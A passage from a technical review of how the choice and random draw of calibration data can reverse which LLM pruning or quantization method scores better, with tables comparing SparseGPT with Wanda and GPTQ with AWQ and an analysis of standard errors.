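$$\sigma_{\text{gap}}=\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

If the gap varies normally around an average of g, the chance that a single draw gives the wrong winner is

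$$P(\text{wrong winner})=\Phi\left(-\frac{|g|}{\sigma_{\text{gap}}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the two methods' scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.71. A single draw of calibration data then gives the wrong winner about once in 400 tries if one method is better by 2 points on average, but about one time in three if it is better by only 0.3 points, even though each method's own scores vary equally in both cases.

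The gap between two scores can also stay steady while both scores move. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) reports results for a 2-bit version of Mistral-7B calibrated on either text from the Pile or an alternative called FragCal, with four random seeds for each. With both texts, the same seed gave an average accuracy about 2 points below the other three. FragCal scored higher with all four seeds, by 0.04 to 0.48 points. This experiment compares two calibration texts, not two compression methods, but if a change in calibration data moved two methods' scores by similar amounts, the gap between them would also stay nearly the same.

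When the gap between methods is large, a few calibration draws are enough to show that another draw won't reverse the ranking. *REAL-Q* (2026) tests its quantization method on Qwen3-0.6B with five draws from WikiText. Perplexity ranged from 21.57 to 21.68, compared with 22.31 for the strongest earlier method. The run in the paper's main results is the best of the five, but even the worst is 0.63 below the earlier method.

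*QuantForge* (2026) lists the difference between two quantization methods for each draw. Its own method, HiRes, beat the older WUSH on all three draws for both models tested.

### SparseGPT against Wanda with different corpora

Williams and Aletras calibrated SparseGPT and Wanda on the same five corpora, with ten draws from each. SparseGPT beat Wanda on all nine models when both were calibrated on C4, but on four of those models Wanda won with at least one other corpus. The table gives SparseGPT's lead over Wanda for those four, in points of average accuracy.

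| Model | C4 | News articles | RedPajama | RefinedWeb | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | +1.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.8 | −0.4 |
| LLaMA-33B | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | +2.3 | −1.0 | +2.2 | +2.9 | +0.9 |
| Vicuna-33B | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

On LLaMA-7B, SparseGPT scores 53.9% when calibrated on C4 and 52.0% when calibrated on Wikipedia. Wanda scores 52.4% with either dataset, so it wins with Wikipedia only because SparseGPT does worse.

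The LLaMA-7B reversal is weak evidence, though, because nearly all of it comes from RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With Wikipedia as calibration data, Wanda scores 58.2% on RTE and SparseGPT 54.4%, a difference of about ten questions out of 277. On the other nine tests, Wanda averages 51.8% and SparseGPT 51.7%.

The larger reversals are less likely to be due to chance. They occur when Vicuna-7B is calibrated on news articles and when the two 33-billion-parameter models are calibrated on Wikipedia. These reversals are between 0.7 and 1.0 points, at least four times the standard error of an average over ten draws.

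Xu and colleagues found a much larger reversal. They pruned the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.1 to 60% unstructured sparsity and averaged eight runs for each corpus. The table gives percentage retention for code and for the average of the four abilities they measured.

| Calibration text | Code: Wanda | Code: SparseGPT | Average: Wanda | Average: SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 37.9 | 30.2 | 62.9 | 61.9 |
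| Wikipedia | 44.8 | 36.4 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| GSM8K | 46.2 | 40.2 | 64.4 | 68.6 |
| MetaMath | 44.5 | 46.2 | 64.3 | 69.3 |
| Balanced mixture | 51.2 | 68.5 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Wanda preserves almost 8 points more coding ability than SparseGPT when the calibration data is C4, but SparseGPT leads by 17 points with the balanced mixture. The standard deviations between runs are all below 1 point, so the random draw of calibration samples can't explain the reversal.

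An engineer who can choose the calibration text should compare the methods using the best text for each. Both methods have their highest average with the mixture, and SparseGPT wins with it by 8.5 points. The C4 result still applies to someone who has to use C4, but a paper that tested only C4 would give the impression that Wanda is the better method for this model.

### When the text puts the test at its floor

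For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, calibrating on C4 gives no useful ranking of the methods on code. At 60% sparsity, Wanda keeps 1.3% of the original model's code score, magnitude pruning 1.2% and SparseGPT 0.4%. These scores would put SparseGPT last, behind magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text. With the balanced mixture, SparseGPT keeps 52.3% and Wanda 14.7%, while magnitude pruning stays at 1.2%.

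If the original model solved 60 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a retention of 1.3% would correspond to less than one problem. All three models are at the floor with C4, so the test can't show which method better preserves coding ability. A large difference between SparseGPT and Wanda appears only with the mixture, which raises two of the models above the floor.

Wanda would probably finish ahead of SparseGPT again if the C4 experiment were repeated, because the standard deviations between runs are only about 0.2 points. But a repeatable ranking doesn't show that any of the compressed models are useful for the task. In the 70-billion-weight model, by contrast, both methods keep at least 30% of the code score with C4, so the reversal there involves models that can still write some working programs.

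### Pruning with new draws from the same corpus

A new calibration sample from the same corpus can also change scores considerably. Williams and Aletras compressed LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT once for each of ten samples from C4, and the resulting models scored between 52.7% and 61.7% on RTE and between 66.4% and 73.0% on BoolQ.

RTE's nine-point range amounts to only 25 questions because the test is so short, and the lowest score is exactly what a model would get by always answering "yes". The range on BoolQ is harder to dismiss because it covers more than 200 of the test's 3,270 questions, and random gains and losses would mostly cancel out over a test that long. More likely, some calibration draws make the model more inclined to answer "yes", which would change many answers in the same direction.

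Perplexity doesn't always reveal this instability. The researchers pruned Vicuna-7B with SparseGPT ten times, each time using a different sample of news articles as calibration data. The ten pruned models had an average WikiText perplexity of 12.72, with a standard deviation of only 0.18, but their BoolQ scores ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%.

Averaging over all ten tests makes the ranking steadier. With C4 as the calibration data, the standard deviation of LLaMA-7B's average score is 0.4 points for SparseGPT and 0.3 for Wanda, while the gap between the two methods' averages is 1.5 points. If the scores vary independently, the formula above gives a reversal in only about 0.1% of draws. For LLaMA-33B, where the gap is 0.3 points, it gives a reversal in about 30%. On BoolQ alone, Wanda would beat SparseGPT in about a third of draws even for LLaMA-7B.

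These reversal rates are estimated from published averages and standard deviations. Williams and Aletras appear to have used the same calibration sets for both methods, so they could count how often the winner changed, but they don't report the winner for each set. If the two methods' scores tend to rise and fall together across sets, the true reversal rates are lower than estimated.

Sun and colleagues compared the perplexity of the same two methods over five draws of calibration data. At 50% unstructured sparsity, both methods averaged 7.25 on LLaMA-7B, so a single draw that favoured one would be weak evidence that it is better. With the 2:4 pattern, SparseGPT's perplexity was 0.54 lower, a gap more than twice the standard deviation of either method.

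No published study seems to have tested directly how often matched calibration draws reverse the accuracy ranking of two pruning methods. The closest is *ACE* (2025), which lists perplexity for three pruning methods on three draws, all with LLaMA-7B:

| Method | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 7.89 | 8.19 | 7.76 |
| RIA | 7.27 | 7.28 | 7.26 |
| The paper's own method | 7.11 | 7.11 | 7.12 |

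Wanda's perplexity varies by 0.43 across calibration draws, but even its best result is about 0.5 worse than RIA's, so the ranking never changes. The test covers only one model and does not include accuracy scores.

*OPTIMA* (2025) presents a method that recalculates the remaining weights after another method has chosen which ones to delete. Applied to the weights that Wanda keeps in the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2, it raised average accuracy by 1.39 points, much more than the standard deviation over five draws, which was at most 0.18. According to the paper, the smallest differences on other models, including a tie on Llama-3.1-8B, are no larger than the noise.

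The amount of calibration text can also reverse a ranking. *Wanda++* (2025) compares two extensions of Wanda on OpenLLaMA-3B and runs each setting 30 times. The more elaborate extension had lower perplexity than the simpler one only when the calibration set was larger than 64 sequences of 64 tokens.

Many papers still rely on one calibration set. *PALS* (2026), which gives different layers different sparsities, reports nine runs, but all used the same calibration text and differed only in how the software broke ties. *PALS* argues that its activation statistics should be stable because they come from about 262,000 tokens per layer. That is plausible, but when two methods score almost the same, their ranking could still change with the calibration text.

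### GPTQ against AWQ on five matched draws

Singh directly tested whether calibration data can reverse which quantization method wins, using chat versions of four models. For each of five draws of calibration data, Singh quantized each model to four bits, once with GPTQ and once with AWQ. Both methods received the same 128 C4 sequences in the same order, so a difference between them could not come from different calibration text. Singh then tested all the models on 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,000 GSM8K problems.

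The table gives GPTQ's score minus AWQ's, in points. A positive number means that GPTQ won.

| Model and test | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | −2.9 | −1.4 | +1.2 | −2.8 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | −11.1 | −9.8 | −8.0 | −8.8 | −10.7 | −9.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | −0.9 | −9.1 | −2.3 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | +2.1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2.3 | +3.5 | +1.8 |
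| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.6 | −2.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | −1.6 | −2.7 | −4.7 | +1.8 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | +2.3 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −3.6 | −3.4 | −1.3 |

The winner changes in five of the eight rows. Singh had decided before the experiment that three changes would be enough to support the claim that the draw can reverse the ranking.

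In each of those five rows, exactly one draw gives a different winner from the other four. Someone who used a single draw would therefore have found the majority winner in 35 of the 40 comparisons. An error rate of one in eight is better than "five of eight" may suggest, but it is still high for choosing a method.

Calibration data can change the size of the lead even when it doesn't change the winner. For Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ beats GPTQ on MMLU with every draw of calibration data, but the lead ranges from 0.9 to 9.1 points. A paper that happened to use the second draw would report a large advantage.

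### How firm are the five reversals?

The two reversals on MMLU are much firmer than the three on GSM8K. On MMLU, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 0.36 points for both models. The draws that favour GPTQ do so by 1.2 and 1.8 points, or more than three and five standard errors. A different set of similar questions would probably have shown the same reversals.

On GSM8K, the standard error is between 1.3 and 1.4 points, and the gap is less than two standard errors in all three draws that reversed the winner. The winner did change on these 1,000 problems, but another 1,000 might have given a different pattern. Singh acknowledges that the GSM8K runs were too small. This uncertainty affects only small gaps, since AWQ's lead of nearly ten points on Qwen2.5-1.5B is clear with every draw.

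More calibration draws would make the MMLU ranking steadier, but more questions wouldn't help much. For each model, the less stable method's score varies between draws by 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions. On GSM8K the two sources of variation are about the same size, so a better test would need more draws and more questions.

Averaging over the five draws makes the choice of winner more stable. Singh resampled both the draws and the questions 2,000 times and checked how often the average gap changed sign. The sign changed in under 5% of resamples for six of the eight rows, including three where the winner had varied between individual draws. The two exceptions were on GSM8K, where the sign changed in 12.6% of resamples for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

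These percentages are probably too optimistic, because resampling five draws can't show what a sixth would look like. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU, the resampled average changed sign only 4.5% of the time, but a standard 95% interval based on the same five gaps runs from −3.4 to +0.9 points, so GPTQ could still be slightly better on average. Singh also warns against treating five draws as enough. If the average gap and the spread stayed the same, establishing a winner on MMLU would take ten or eleven draws for either this model or Llama-3.1-8B.

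The experiment covers only 4-bit quantization with two methods, two tests and one corpus, so it can't show how often calibration data reverses the ranking of pruning methods. SparseGPT's scores vary more between calibration draws than those of quantization methods, but the gaps between pruning methods are often larger too.

### If modern models are robust, why does the winner change?

Paglieri and colleagues found that the choice of calibration text barely affects newer models, which seems to conflict with these results. Singh replies that they studied one method at a time and never measured the gap between two. They also changed the kind of text, while Singh drew different samples from the same corpus. Both findings could be true if changing the calibration data moves each score very little but the gap between the methods is even smaller.

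That argument is sound, but it doesn't fully describe Singh's data. GPTQ's MMLU score varied across draws by 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, about 4 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 6.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. Most of these differences are large, so the experiment also casts some doubt on the robustness finding. The conflict may come from the tests, since Paglieri and colleagues did not use MMLU, or from differences between the models. Model size alone can't explain it, because both studies included an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

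Singh also claims that a ranking is unstable when the gap between methods is small and their individual scores vary by more than that gap. In seven of the eight rows, at least one method's score varied across draws by more than the average gap, but in two of those seven, the same method won in every draw.

For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, GPTQ's score varied by 1.6 points across five calibration draws and AWQ's by 1.2, but GPTQ won with all five, by an average of only 0.6 points. The standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the two scores, so a draw that was bad for one method tended to be bad for the other. For Llama-3.1-8B the correlation was about −0.7, which made the gap between the methods less stable than either score. Five draws are too few to measure these correlations well, but the two cases show why it is safer to calculate the gap for each draw than to infer its stability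 from each method's range.
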